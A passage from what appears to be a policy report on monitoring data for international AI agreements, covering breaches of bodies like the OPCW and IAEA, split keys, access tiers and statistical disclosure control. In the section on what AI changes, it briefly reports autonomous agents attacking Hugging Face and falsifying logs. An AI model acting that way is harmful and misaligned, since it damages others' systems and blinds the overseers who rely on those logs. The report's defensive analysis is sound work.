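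Nobody has put real numbers into the model for AI, so the entries below are judgements:

| Data | Enough to deter cheating? | Safe enough to share? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of large civilian sites | Only for a limit on the sites themselves | Yes, since much of it is already public |
| Inventory of military sites | Useful, but does not show what the chips do | Probably not |
| Dates and sizes of declared runs | Not without a way to check them | Probably for states, less so for developers |
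| Detailed usage records from civilian sites | Probably, for those sites | Doubtful, if they help a rival catch up |
| Detailed usage records from mixed or military sites | Probably, for those sites | No |
| A bare yes or no from a trusted device | Yes, if nobody can fool it | Yes, if it reveals nothing else |

The pessimists are right that no kind of data states could share today clearly passes both tests for a rule about training runs, but how much monitoring an agreement needs also depends on its terms. On 100,000 H100 chips at half speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes a little over two days, while one of 5 × 10²⁶ takes nearly four months. If a monitor has a 20 per cent chance each month of noticing a secret run, it has about a 59 per cent chance over four months and hardly any over two days. A high threshold is therefore much easier to police, but it allows more powerful models to go unreported,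 increasingly so as training methods improve.

The temptation to cheat also depends on what the agreement forbids. The agreement Daley imagines would not cap training runs, so a state could do the same training openly and would gain less by cheating. But if the leading state believes a short lead could become permanent, it may be unwilling even to warn others, and better monitoring would not persuade it to negotiate.

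Coe and Vaynman mention one more solution: a third party could see everything and report only whether each state is complying. In principle, this would verify compliance without exposing a state's secrets to its rivals, and a secretariat running a monitoring store could play that role. The UN inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be such a third party, but American intelligence infiltrated their teams.

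## How could a central store be breached?

A secretariat that sees every state's records would be an obvious target for espionage. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that attempts to defeat an AI agreement would come from well-resourced governments. The designers of a monitoring store would have to assume the same about attempts to steal its data.

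A government that wanted the data could break into the network from outside or recruit a staff member. It could get a copy from a member state that had received the data lawfully. It could also gain access through an equipment supplier or a national reporting office, the government body that collects one country's records and sends them to the secretariat.

| Route | What the attacker would get | Main defence |
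|---|---|---|
| Outside intrusion | Whatever the stolen account or server can reach | Narrow access rights, offline storage, early deletion |
| Staff member working for a state | The files that person handles, and what the inspectors suspect | Split keys and access logs |
| Member state passing data on | Everything that state may see | Sending members less in the first place |
| Supplier or national office | One country's records, or everything if the whole store uses a faulty component | Independent checks on equipment; separate national systems |

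### Intrusion from outside

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees the destruction of chemical weapons. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*, Dutch military intelligence stopped an operation against the OPCW by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, on 13 April 2018. ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018) reports that four officers had parked a hired car next to the OPCW's offices. The boot held equipment for hacking wifi networks, and an antenna lay under a jacket on the rear shelf. The equipment was running when the Dutch intervened, and the officers left it behind, so there is little doubt that they were attempting a breach. But they were still preparing to enter the network, and nobody has shown that this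 team took any OPCW data. The OPCW (2018) said only that it had seen more cyber activity since the start of that year.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* summarises an indictment of the same four men and three colleagues. The officers allegedly began by sending deceptive emails to capture passwords. If that failed, or if a stolen account could not open the files they wanted, a team allegedly travelled to the target's location and attacked the local wifi.

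One of those trips is the closest parallel to a breach of a monitoring store. The World Anti-Doping Agency keeps a central database of athletes' medical and drug-testing records. In Rio de Janeiro in August 2016, the officers allegedly captured an Olympic official's login and used it to access one account in that database. They could read only the records that account had rights to, and this limit kept them from compromising the wider database. Encryption would not have stopped them, because a system decrypts files for anyone who logs in correctly.

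The officers then allegedly published private information about some 250 athletes from almost 30 countries, posing as a group of activists, and contacted about 186 reporters to publicise it. They had altered some of the documents. A thief could do the same with AI monitoring data, for example by publishing a real chip inventory with a few numbers changed. If each contributor digitally signed its records, the secretariat could expose the forgeries, although the signatures would also confirm that the other stolen records were genuine.

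Other thefts from international bodies have involved less sensitive data. In November 2012 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, admitted that one of its servers had been hacked. A group calling itself Parastoo had posted contact details for more than 100 of the agency's experts (Associated Press, *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked*, 2012). A Western diplomat did not believe that the group had any information about the agency's confidential inspection work (Sonatype, *U.N. atom agency says stolen information on hacker site*, 2012). Parastoo claimed to have a "total backup" of the server (Infosecurity Magazine, *UN nuclear agency compromised by anti-Israel hacktivists*), but this remains unproven.

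The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) confirmed in January 2025 that a breach involved about 42,000 recruitment records covering 11,929 people. The records included names, dates of birth and employment histories, but no passwords or passport details. ICAO said the incident did not affect aviation safety or security systems.

An intelligence service can still use lists of experts and job applicants to choose whom to deceive or recruit. The public record probably leaves out the worst cases. Parastoo announced its theft, and someone using the name Natohub claimed to have released the ICAO records, but a government that had secretly copied an inspection archive would have good reason not to disclose it.

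### A member of staff

A staff member already has a valid login and knows which files matter. American intelligence used the UN inspection teams in Iraq for this kind of access. In a more recent case, a confidential IAEA report quoted by Murphy, a Reuters reporter, in June 2025 claimed "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said the discovery dated back a few years and that the agency held documents from member states as well as its own assessments. Iran called the accusation slanderous and said the agency had offered no proof. Grossi's quoted remarks do not explain how Iran got the documents, so the case is evidence of a loss but does not show whether an insider was involved.

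If the IAEA is right, the thief in this case was the state under inspection. Such a state already has its own records but doesn't know what the inspectors think of them. A government that read an AI secretariat's working notes would learn which of its data centres the analysts suspected and which kinds of cheating they had missed. The notes would therefore need as much protection as the companies' data.

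People with access to the store could also be paid to leak data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Few inspectors could earn that much in a career. Iran complained about the offer in a letter to the IAEA and stressed the need for confidentiality. There is no sign that any IAEA employee has responded to the offer.

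Splitting the decryption key makes it harder for one corrupt employee to open the archive. Software divides the key into, say, five pieces, any three of which can rebuild it. One method is to choose a random parabola whose height at zero is the key, and to give each of five officials a different point on it. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, but with suitable arithmetic, every possible key remains equally likely to someone who has only two. If each official had an independent 5 per cent chance of working for a hostile state, the chance that at least three did would be about 0.1 per cent.

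Choosing the officials who hold the keys would be as much a diplomatic question as a technical one, because they might not be independent. If three of them came from allied countries, the alliance could open the archive, and if three refused to cooperate, nobody could open it.

Split keys also cannot protect the data that analysts need to read for their daily work. A log of who opened which file, and when, would show if an employee downloaded 5,000 records on a Sunday. It would be much less useful against someone who opened their usual files and memorized the contents.

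### Member states

Once a member state has a readable copy, the secretariat's encryption no longer protects it. The IAEA sent member states a confidential report on Iran on 13 November 2026. The Associated Press saw the report and published its story the same day, which the Los Angeles Times carried. Reuters also saw the IAEA's confidential report of May 2025. Neither news agency named its source, so the leaks could have come from a government or from IAEA staff.

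The secretariat could put small, hidden differences in each state's copy of a report to help trace leaks. But a government that passed on only the gist would be hard to identify, and tracing a leak would not undo it. Sending out less data is a surer protection, although it gives states less to check for themselves.

In 2025, Iran also complained that the IAEA itself had passed information to a state. On 10 June, three days before Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* relayed a report by Iran's Fars news agency. An Iranian intelligence source had told Fars that captured Israeli documents showed the IAEA secretly giving Israel confidential Iranian letters. The IAEA had allegedly also given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later murdered.

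The published documents did not establish this. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* describes an Israeli request to meet Grossi and emails between Israel's ambassador and someone called "Ali" about a conference panel. The Iranian outlet identified Ali as an IAEA representative, but the emails were apparently with the University of Washington. The JNS article came from an Israeli newspaper, so it is not a neutral source. But in its own letters, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran accused Grossi of inaction and complicity in the attacks without mentioning any transfer of data. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported that Grossi called the claim "lies" and said the bombed sites were already well known.

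The accusation has persisted anyway. *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran's Adversaries*, an article from the partisan outlet Al-Ahed News, reports that Iran's atomic energy chief repeated it in November 2026. Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites at the time, though it cited the threat of further attacks as the reason.

An AI secretariat should expect similar accusations, especially if someone sabotaged a data centre on its list. The secretariat's logs could show what its systems had sent out, but they could not prove that no employee had photographed a screen.

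### Suppliers and national offices

A national office may be easier to attack than the secretariat. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the GRU officers compromised the wifi of a hotel in Lausanne during an anti-doping conference in September 2016. They used it to reach the laptop of a senior official from Canada's anti-doping agency, and colleagues then used the stolen login to enter the agency's networks in Canada. The team that the Dutch stopped in The Hague and escorted out of the country had also planned to travel to Spiez, Switzerland, where an OPCW-accredited laboratory was analysing the nerve agent that Britain had linked to the poisoning of a former GRU officer.

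An intruder who broke into an office like this would normally get one country's records. If the office also had an account that could search the whole store, the intruder could use that too, so an office that only submits data should not have one.

A compromised supplier could do far more damage, because if every office used the same storage software or encryption device, a hidden weakness in it could give an attacker access to all of them and to every piece of a split key. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a severe security problem for monitoring through AI chips, and suggest open hardware designs that many experts have examined. A supplier could also help a state falsify data. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would prove their location with a private key, and warn that anyone who extracted the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. The remedy is for rival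 states to examine the equipment before using it and to avoid relying on one manufacturer. None of the breaches described here began with a supplier, so the case for this risk rests on engineering judgement.

### What AI changes

The GRU's alleged method required skilled people, some of whom had to travel. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by nearly 700 autonomous agents suggests that attackers may soon depend less on skilled people. An attacker with that many agents could probe every national office at once and keep trying for months. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart listed threats from highly capable AI among the main difficulties for verification.

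The Hugging Face agents also falsified logs, so an access log is useful only if the store sends it to a separate machine that an intruder cannot alter. The incident is weak evidence about how well a treaty archive would withstand an attack, since Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models and would not have been guarded the same way.

Defenders can also use AI, to search the store's software for flaws and to read access logs that are too long for people to review. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. The secretariat would be in the awkward position of getting the best defensive models from the companies it monitors, and would have to decide whether to let those models see the data.

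Offline storage remains a strong defence against any remote attacker. A program cannot copy a disk that is kept in a locked room and disconnected from any network unless a person helps. But access is slow, because staff must check the request and fetch the disk. This delay is tolerable for last year's training declarations but not for data needed during an ongoing incident.

### One archive, many archives or none

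The architecture determines how much one break-in can expose. Suppose ten countries each monitor 20 data centres, and every site files a detailed monthly report. After five years there are 12,000 reports.

| Architecture | Break-in at the secretariat | Break-in at one national office | Cost to verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central database | Up to 12,000 reports from ten countries | Up to 1,200 reports, if the office keeps copies | Low, since analysts can recheck anything |
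| National stores answering queries | Past answers, and any new ones the intruder can request | Up to 1,200 reports from one country | A state might alter or withhold its records |
| No retention of raw data | Findings, and any reports that arrive during the break-in | Reports awaiting a check | Nobody can fully re-examine an old case |

National stores do not necessarily reduce the average loss. If the central database has a 5 per cent chance of a total breach each year, the average loss is 600 reports a year. Ten national stores with the same 5 per cent risk also lose an average of 600, because breaches are smaller but more frequent, with a 40 per cent chance of at least one each year. If the national stores are less secure and each has a 10 per cent risk, the average loss doubles.

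The argument for national stores is that losing all the data at once is probably more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of it. A thief with all the records can compare countries and look for patterns that no single country's data would show. With national stores, a country with poor security mainly exposes its own secrets. The stores still need to limit the number and kind of queries they answer, or an intruder at the secretariat could get the data by asking for it.

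To stop a state from rewriting its records later, its national office could send the secretariat a hash of each report on the day it is filed. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It changes if anyone edits the file, but it does not show that the original report was true. The office would have to add a long random number to each report before hashing it, or an outsider could try every plausible chip count until the hash matched.

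Deleting raw data soon after checking it reduces what a thief can find, but the benefit depends on how quickly someone notices the intruder:

reports exposed = reports per month × (months kept + months the intruder stays)

If a central store receives 200 reports a month and keeps each for five years, an intruder who stays for six months can take 13,200 reports, made up of the 12,000 already stored and the 1,200 that arrive during the intrusion. Keeping each report for only one month reduces the total to 1,400. If the defenders remove the intruder within a day, the loss is about 12,000 reports with five-year retention and 200 with one-month retention. Many reports can therefore be lost even with quick deletion if the defenders are slow to detect the intruder.

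Companies might have to store training data and users' prompts so that a monitor could check their claims. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting such data, storing it in its owner's country and, when nothing looks wrong, keeping it for perhaps only days. They estimate that storage adds about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running a model on the same data, so cost would not force anyone to delete it and deletion would need a firm rule.

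Deleting raw data after a week would make some violations harder to investigate. A large training run can last for months, and a whistleblower may come forward a year after it ends. Monitors would have to check the data as it arrives and rely on their earlier findings in any later dispute.

Keeping a random sample would preserve some evidence. In one version that Baker and colleagues describe, the monitor sees only hashes and chooses among them blindly, and the developer stores the matching data. With a 1 per cent sample, a thief could steal only 1 per cent of the data. If a violation left traces in 300 records, the sample would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, though the monitor would still have to recognise it as suspicious. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer who learns the choices while the work is under way might change its behaviour to distort the sample.

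Deletion also has to cover backups and discarded machines. In 2012, Parastoo took the experts' details from an old server that the IAEA had already shut down. According to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012), nobody had wiped it.

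## Who should be allowed to see which data?

Deletion and offline storage limit what a thief can take, but monitoring data is useless unless somebody reads it. If every reader had the same rights, the secretariat would have to show raw usage records to all the member states or hide them from its own analysts. The usual solution is to set up access tiers, which are classes of users with a defined right to see certain data at a certain level of detail. The designers have to decide who belongs in each tier and how much they see. For a training run of 1.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an analyst might see that figure, a diplomat might see "above 10²⁶", and a journalist might learn only that the run took place.

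Many organisations grant access on a need-to-know basis, which means a person may read a record only if their current task requires it, whatever their rank.

### The chemical weapons rules

The OPCW, which the Russian officers targeted in 2018, has a detailed policy of this kind. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites, so they come across trade secrets. Under its Policy on Confidentiality (OPCW, 2017), information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so. The Director-General can also classify it as confidential if a leak could reasonably be expected to harm that state or the working of the treaty.

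The confidentiality level depends on how much damage disclosure could do and how much of an advantage it could give someone over others. The advantage test would suit AI data well because a competitor could gain from knowing a developer's training schedule even if the developer could not point to any specific damage.

| Level | Effect of a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Prejudicial to the treaty, or to a state, company or person | General reports on verification; routine confidential letters |
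| Protected | Possibly substantial damage | Inspection plans and reports; unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Chemical samples; site plans; lists of customers and the quantities they bought |

The state decides the confidentiality level of anything it supplies, including its annual declarations, which can be given any of the three levels. If it forgets to mark something that looks confidential, the Director-General applies a provisional level and asks the state which level it should have. For documents that staff write, the author proposes a level and the Director-General makes the final decision.

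A document's classification level determines how carefully people must handle it, not who may read it. The policy gives every member state an "unconditional need to know" any information it requires to be sure that the others are complying. The staff routinely send states this information, even when it is Highly Protected, and a state cannot block its release by choosing a higher level.

Secure delivery can be slow. In a handbook supplement, the OPCW (2008) asked governments not to send classified material by email, post, courier or ordinary fax. To collect verification documents, an accredited diplomat had to make an appointment and pick them up in front of two members of staff. Such a procedure would be tolerable for an annual declaration of computing capacity but not for an urgent warning.

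Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant can keep some of its most sensitive papers, such as process diagrams, site plans and customer lists, locked up on site. Inspectors read them there, and the papers never go to the headquarters in The Hague. If inspectors happen to see a secret unrelated to chemical weapons, they must not record it.

Staff members get access to the confidential information they need for their jobs, as specified in their job descriptions. A senior official must authorise access to Highly Protected material in writing, case by case. The staff must notify a state at least 30 days before an employee gains access to confidential information about its territory. Where possible, files carry a code instead of the plant's name. Employees also sign secrecy agreements, which the OPCW (2015) applies during their employment and for five years afterwards.

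Removing a classification is harder than applying one. The OPCW cannot lower the classification level of a state's information without that state's written consent, and the classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date. Declassifying a document does not make it public. The Director-General can publish general information about how the treaty is working, and unclassified information about a particular state if that state agrees. Requests for anything more go to the member states' governing bodies.

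Members may also want to show confidential evidence to an outside body, for example when they take a case to the UN Security Council. The Director-General drafts a less sensitive version where possible, asks the state concerned for written consent and puts the proposal to a governing body. The recipients may have to return the evidence or view it only on a screen during a meeting. A state is not allowed to refuse consent to escape its obligations, but a state accused of cheating would presumably claim that it was protecting real secrets, and the members would have to decide whether to believe it.

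### Researchers and bank supervisors

The test-ban organisation (CTBTO) gives all its data to every signatory, so it needs access tiers only for outsiders. Its *vDec* lists the conditions for researchers, who use the recordings to study subjects such as tsunamis and climate change. Access is free, but the researchers' organisation must sign a contract for an approved project and receives only the data the project needs. At most three named people may request data under each contract, and they must state their nationality. They may publish their findings but may not publish or pass on the raw data. A reader who doubts a finding must therefore apply for a separate contract to check it.

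An AI secretariat could offer academics a similar contract for data too detailed to publish. The limit of three people would make a leak easier to trace, but the CTBTO's experience with earthquake recordings is weak evidence of how well such a contract would protect data that a rival badly wanted.

Bank supervisors have more experience of pooling commercial secrets. The financial crisis of 2007–09 showed them how little they knew about what the largest banks owed one another. In 2013 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, set up the International Data Hub. Supervisors collect data from the banks based in their own countries and send it to the hub, which combines the data and sends back reports.

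The Federal Reserve Board's *Supporting Statement for the Report of Institution-to-Aggregate Granular Data* (2025) describes the American part of this arrangement. Eight banks report every quarter on what they own and owe, broken down by currency, country and type of borrower or lender, among other things. The Board publishes none of this data. It estimates that each report takes a bank 579 hours to prepare, so detailed reporting takes a lot of work even without added security.

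In *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects*, Tissot and Bese Goksu explain that the hub shares figures linking two institutions, such as how much Bank X has lent to Bank Y, only with supervisors in the reporting countries. A wider group can receive totals that hide the banks' identities. According to the BIS, this group consists of designated staff at selected international financial institutions. They get these reports only occasionally and only if every home supervisor approves, and nobody else can have the data.

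Access to the hub's data has widened slowly. When the hub opened, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2013), which coordinates financial regulators, announced that only the participating national supervisors would receive reports. Four years later, Tissot and Bese Goksu reported that the participants were still working out the details of sharing with international institutions. They called data sharing "a trust-building exercise". Countries had to assess one another's confidentiality rules before they could join, and the hub started with data on the banks' lending and later added their funding and full balance sheets.

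The hub is encouraging because governments have used it to pool valuable company data for over a decade. But bank supervisors want to prevent the same crises and are not preparing for war with one another. Even with these advantages, in 2017 some of the world's most important banks were based in countries that had not joined.

The hub shows detailed data to the countries that contribute it. If an AI agreement copied this rule, a country without a frontier developer would see very little, even though it might want warnings more than any other country. Either the United States or China could also veto any report to a wider audience. The excluded states might consider this unfair, or might not believe findings they could not check.

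### A tier table for one training run

Suppose an agreement requires states to declare every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer declares the run from the earlier example, in which 50,000 chips work for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation and perform 1.56 × 10²⁶ operations. The table shows one way to divide the declaration according to who may see each part. The idea of keeping some papers on site comes from the OPCW, and the rest is based on judgements about who needs which data.

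| Field | Public | All member states | Cleared technical panel | Home state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of runs worldwide | Name and country | Name and country | Ownership records |
| Total FLOP | Quarterly total for all runs | "Above 10²⁶" | 1.56 × 10²⁶ | Log of each job |
| Dates | Nothing for single runs | Quarter in which the run ended | Start and end dates | Daily schedule |
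| Chips | Nothing | Type; "10,000 to 100,000" | Type; 50,000 | Serial numbers |
| Location | Nothing | Address of a large civilian site, otherwise the country | Address | Floor plans and security arrangements |
| Utilisation | Nothing | Nothing | 40 per cent | Continuous readings |
| Network layout and outages | Nothing | Nothing | Summary, read on site | Diagrams and repair records |
| Model, code and training data | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Only what national law already requires |
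| Result of the check | Number of unresolved cases | Pass, fail or unresolved | Reasons and remaining doubts | Questions from the panel |

Member states could not repeat the panel's calculations, but they could compare the list of runs with their own intelligence. If satellite images showed a huge new data centre in a country that had declared no runs, they could ask why.

To rule out a second, hidden run, the panel would have to judge whether 40 per cent utilisation was plausible, and it might ask to read some of the job logs in the home state. It needs the right to read them, because records a state can refuse to show are not much use as evidence.

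The arrangement suits a commercial developer better than an army. If the armed forces owned the chips, the home state would probably want to withhold most of the data meant for the panel, and the panel could then verify very little.

Need-to-know should also apply within the panel. Suppose it has 12 members and receives 40 declarations a year, and three randomly chosen members check each one. On average a member sees ten declarations, so one spy could steal a quarter of them. Two spies working together would see about 18. But a member who sees only ten may miss a pattern across all 40, such as one developer whose utilisation is always oddly low. At least one person would need to see every declaration, and spies would try hardest to recruit that person.

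### Ways the tiers could fail

States would tend to classify too much, because a leak would hurt them and unnecessary secrecy would do them little harm. The OPCW's rules also encourage overclassification. If inspectors are unsure how sensitive something is, they must treat it as Highly Protected. A document that staff compile must be classified at least as high as its highest-classified source, so one secret number can put a 40-page report in the top category. Authors can mark each paragraph separately or move the secrets into an annex, which makes the rest easier to release, but the report as a whole keeps the top marking.

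Over-classification would do the most damage to an AI agreement if the classification level also decided who could see the data. A state could then move a developer's name from "all member states" to "home state only" by raising its classification, leaving the other states with nothing to compare. The OPCW prevents this by separating how data is handled from who may see it, and an AI treaty could do the same by including the table's columns in its text. A state that wanted to withhold a field for one run would have to give the panel a reason and an end date. Some governments might refuse to join on those terms.

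Staffing would be just as contentious. The secretariat would need specialists in chips and large training runs, and many of them would come from the United States and China. The OPCW's 30-day notice gives a state time to object to an employee, but the rule does not mention a veto. If an AI agreement included one, the United States and China would probably each use it against the other's citizens. Only analysts the United States had accepted would then read American records, so China would have less reason to believe their findings.

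As a compromise, an analyst from a rival state could read the file together with one from a third country, on a screen in a room without phones. This would stop the analyst from copying the file but not from remembering it. Requiring analysts to keep secrets for five years after they leave might be long enough to protect a chip count, but perhaps not the address of a military data centre, which may still be in the same place. For the most sensitive logs, analysts from rival states could instead examine the checking method and try it on invented data. They would learn whether the method worked, but would have to trust someone else to apply it to the real records.

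The thirty-day notice period is too long for an emergency, and several notices at once might warn a state that the secretariat has begun investigating one of its sites. Clearing a pool of analysts in advance would help with both problems. Replacing site names with codes would conceal data centres less well than it conceals chemical plants, because the chip count identifies a site if it is the only data centre in the country with 50,000 chips.

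The arrangement in the table also leaks information. Suppose the public total for one quarter is 1.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the member states' list shows that only one run ended in that quarter. Every member state then knows that run's exact compute, which was meant for the panel. If two developers each finished one run in the quarter, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. If the data centre's owner had also announced its chip count, and the developer had mentioned the run's dates in an interview, a competitor could calculate the utilisation.

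When combining information in a document makes it more sensitive, OPCW staff must raise the document's classification. But in this example no single document reveals the figure, so an AI secretariat would have to check each planned release against earlier ones and against what outsiders already knew. Here it would have to withhold the quarterly total or make it less precise.

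## How much detail should be removed, and how long should release wait?

Statistical offices face the subtraction problem whenever they publish a total that covers only a few companies. They deal with it by coarsening the data, or making it less exact, before release. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter for such offices, gives a practical reason for doing this. A company that thinks a competitor can work out its figures may refuse to answer the next survey or send false numbers, and a monitoring store would run the same risk.

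### Five ways to blur a figure

The 50,000-chip run in the earlier examples came to 1.56 × 10²⁶ operations. A secretariat could blur that total in several ways:

| Method | What a reader would see | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest 0.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | The true figure must lie between 1.25 and 1.75 × 10²⁶ |
| Range | 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ | A run just above a boundary looks the same as one three times the size |
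| Grouping | One total for all the year's runs | Contributors can subtract their own runs |
| Capping | "10²⁶ or more" | The largest runs all look alike |
| Suppression | Nothing | Readers may recover the figure from other totals |

Even simple rounding can protect utilisation. A competitor that knew the exact chip count and dates, but saw only the rounded figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶, could place utilisation between 32 and 45 per cent, hardly better than the 30 to 50 per cent it would have assumed anyway. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 × 10²⁶ would reveal utilisation almost exactly, narrowing the range to between 40 and 42 per cent.

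Suppression is harder to get right. In sdcTools' example, an industry produces €56,600 million in total, and two of its three branches produce €47,600 million and €8,002 million. Withholding only the third branch's figure doesn't protect it, because anyone can subtract the other two from the total and get €998 million. The statistical office also has to withhold a second figure that isn't sensitive itself, a practice called secondary suppression.

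An AI secretariat would face the same problem when publishing totals for successive periods. If it withheld the total for a quarter in which only one run ended, but published the other three quarters and the annual total, readers could recover the missing number by subtraction, so it would have to withhold another quarter too.

Readers can also use published figures to narrow down withheld ones. Suppose a table shows that country A has 7 units of computing and country B has 3, and that together they use 6 for training and 4 for running finished models, but leaves out how each country divides its share. B can use at most 3 units for training, so A must be using between 3 and 6.

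### Which totals are safe to publish?

Statistical offices use three main tests to decide whether a total reveals too much about one contributor. Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* lists the same three for Ireland's statistics office.

- **Minimum number of contributors.** The total must cover at least a set number of contributors, usually three, which rules out the two-developer subtraction described earlier.
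- **Dominance.** The total is unsafe if the largest few contributors hold more than a set percentage of it.
- **The p% rule.** The total is unsafe if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within p per cent.

In symbols, if X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the p% rule forbids release when:

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

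Suppose three companies hold 60, 35 and 5 units of computing, and the secretariat wants to publish the total of 100. The total passes the first test because it has three contributors, and it passes a dominance test that allows the largest contributor up to 90 per cent of the total. But the second company can subtract its own 35 and conclude that the largest holds at most 65. That is only 8.3 per cent above the true figure, so a 10 per cent rule forbids release. In the formula, the remaining 5 units are less than 10 per cent of 60.

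The other companies learn less. The largest can work out that the second holds at most 40, which is 14 per cent above the true figure, and the smallest can work out only that the largest holds at most 95. The second company's estimate of the largest is always the closest any single contributor can make, so the rule needs to apply only to that estimate.

A dominance test on the combined share of the two largest contributors would also catch this case, but sdcTools prefers the p% rule because that test sometimes blocks a harmless total. If the holdings were 52, 50 and 8, the second company's estimate of the largest holding would be 60, more than 15 per cent too high. A 10 per cent rule would allow release, but the matching dominance test would forbid it because the top two hold about 93 per cent of the total.

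The basic p% rule assumes that the second company knows nothing about the smaller contributors. This is unrealistic for AI, since anyone can buy satellite images of a large data centre. A stricter version accounts for this by requiring the leftover amount to be at least (p/q) × x₁, where q is the percentage error in outsiders' existing estimates. If companies could estimate one another's holdings to within 40 per cent, a 10 per cent rule would require at least 15 leftover units in the first example, instead of 6. With estimates that accurate, the second company could place the smallest holding between 3 and 7, and therefore the largest between 58 and 62.

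sdcTools also insists that offices keep the value of p secret. Suppose the holdings are 55, 35 and 10, and the secretariat publishes the total under a 10 per cent rule. The second company's estimate is again 65, which is 18 per cent too high. But if it knows the rule, it also knows that the total passed, so 65 must be at least 10 per cent more than the largest holding. The largest therefore holds at most 59.1, only about 7 per cent above the truth. Member states could hardly negotiate a disclosure rule without learning what it was, although they could leave the choice of p to a small technical committee.

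### Why states are harder to guard against

A company normally knows only its own figures, but a government may know those of every company on its territory and can subtract them all at once from a pooled total.

Suppose country A has three companies with 25, 20 and 15 units, and country B has three with 16, 14 and 10. The total is again 100. It easily passes a 10 per cent rule applied company by company, because 55 units remain after removing the two largest holdings and the rule requires only 2.5. But A's government knows its own companies hold 60 units, so it can subtract them and learn that everyone else holds 40. If B is the only other country in the total, that is B's exact capacity.

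sdcTools recommends combining all the branches of one company into a single contributor before applying any test. A secretariat could treat each country the same way. The total in this example would then have only two contributors and would fail the first test.

Rounding the total to the nearest 50 would help here. The secretariat would still publish 100, but the true figure could be anything from 75 to 125, so Country A would learn only that the rest lies between 15 and 65.

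This protection weakens if the secretariat publishes a new total every quarter. Suppose everyone else still holds 40 while country A expands. The published figure jumps from 100 to 150 when the true total reaches 125, and by then A holds 85. A can subtract 85 from 125 to learn that the others hold 40. It could even add a few chips each quarter to find the point at which the figure jumps. Adding random noise, a separate technique, makes this probing less reliable.

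Allies can also combine what they know. sdcTools describes this as unlikely among companies and says there is little point in raising the minimum number of contributors to guard against it, since an office can't tell who is sharing data with whom. But governments routinely share intelligence with their allies. Suppose one power holds 60 units, its rival 25 and everyone else 15. From the total of 100, the first power alone can conclude only that its rival holds at most 40. If its allies tell it that they own 12 of the remaining 15 units, that limit falls to 28, which is 12 per cent above the true figure.

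The secretariat could count each alliance as one contributor, but that might leave so few contributors that it could publish almost nothing. Statistical offices faced a similar problem with foreign trade data, where the usual confidentiality tests would have removed much of the tables, so they protect only the companies that ask for it. The same rule could work for large civilian data centres whose owners already publish their capacity, but armed forces would certainly ask for protection, and most developers probably would too.

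### What coarse data would hide

The more a secretariat blurs the data, the more cheating can go undetected. In the earlier inventory check, a state with 200,000 H100s had enough unexplained computing capacity over thirty days for six secret training runs at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

If the secretariat rounded the chip count to the nearest 50,000, the true number could be anywhere from 175,000 to 225,000. The unexplained capacity would then be enough for two to nine secret runs. To keep the rounding error below one run a month, the secretariat would have to round to about the nearest 15,000 chips or finer. With a threshold of 10²⁶, it could round to the nearest 150,000. Coarse data therefore suit an agreement with a high threshold much better than one with a low threshold.

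Ranges can hide attempts to avoid scrutiny. If a boundary coincides with the threshold, every reader can see which runs exceeded it, but ten runs at 95 per cent of the threshold would look the same as ten small ones. The first group might mean that a developer was splitting up a larger project to stay below the threshold. Somebody needs to see the exact figures, and under the access tiers described earlier that would be the technical panel.

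### How quickly do AI data go stale?

Delay has an advantage over coarsening, because readers eventually get the exact figures. It works only if the data lose their value before release.

Epoch AI's seven-month doubling time for the largest sites shows roughly how fast this happens to chip counts. A developer with twice its rival's capacity is about seven months ahead if the rival grows at that rate. Today's largest site would have 86 per cent of the record capacity after 45 days, 55 per cent after six months, 30 per cent after a year and 9 per cent after two years.

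These figures measure a lead in hardware, which may not last as long as a lead in models. A developer with better methods can make up for having fewer chips. Copying a rival's methods could be quick or slow, so data centre growth is a poor guide to how long a training technique stays valuable.

Different data would need different delays. The periods below are judgements, and apply to public release:

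| Data | When it loses most of its value | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of a training run | When the model launches | Until launch, or a year after the run if that comes first |
| Total FLOP | When several competitors have completed larger runs | About a year |
| Chip count at a large civilian site | When newer sites overtake it | Six months, or none if the owner has published it |
| Utilisation and network layout | When developers change their chips or methods | Two years or more |
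| Outages | When the operator has fixed the weakness | A year after the repair |
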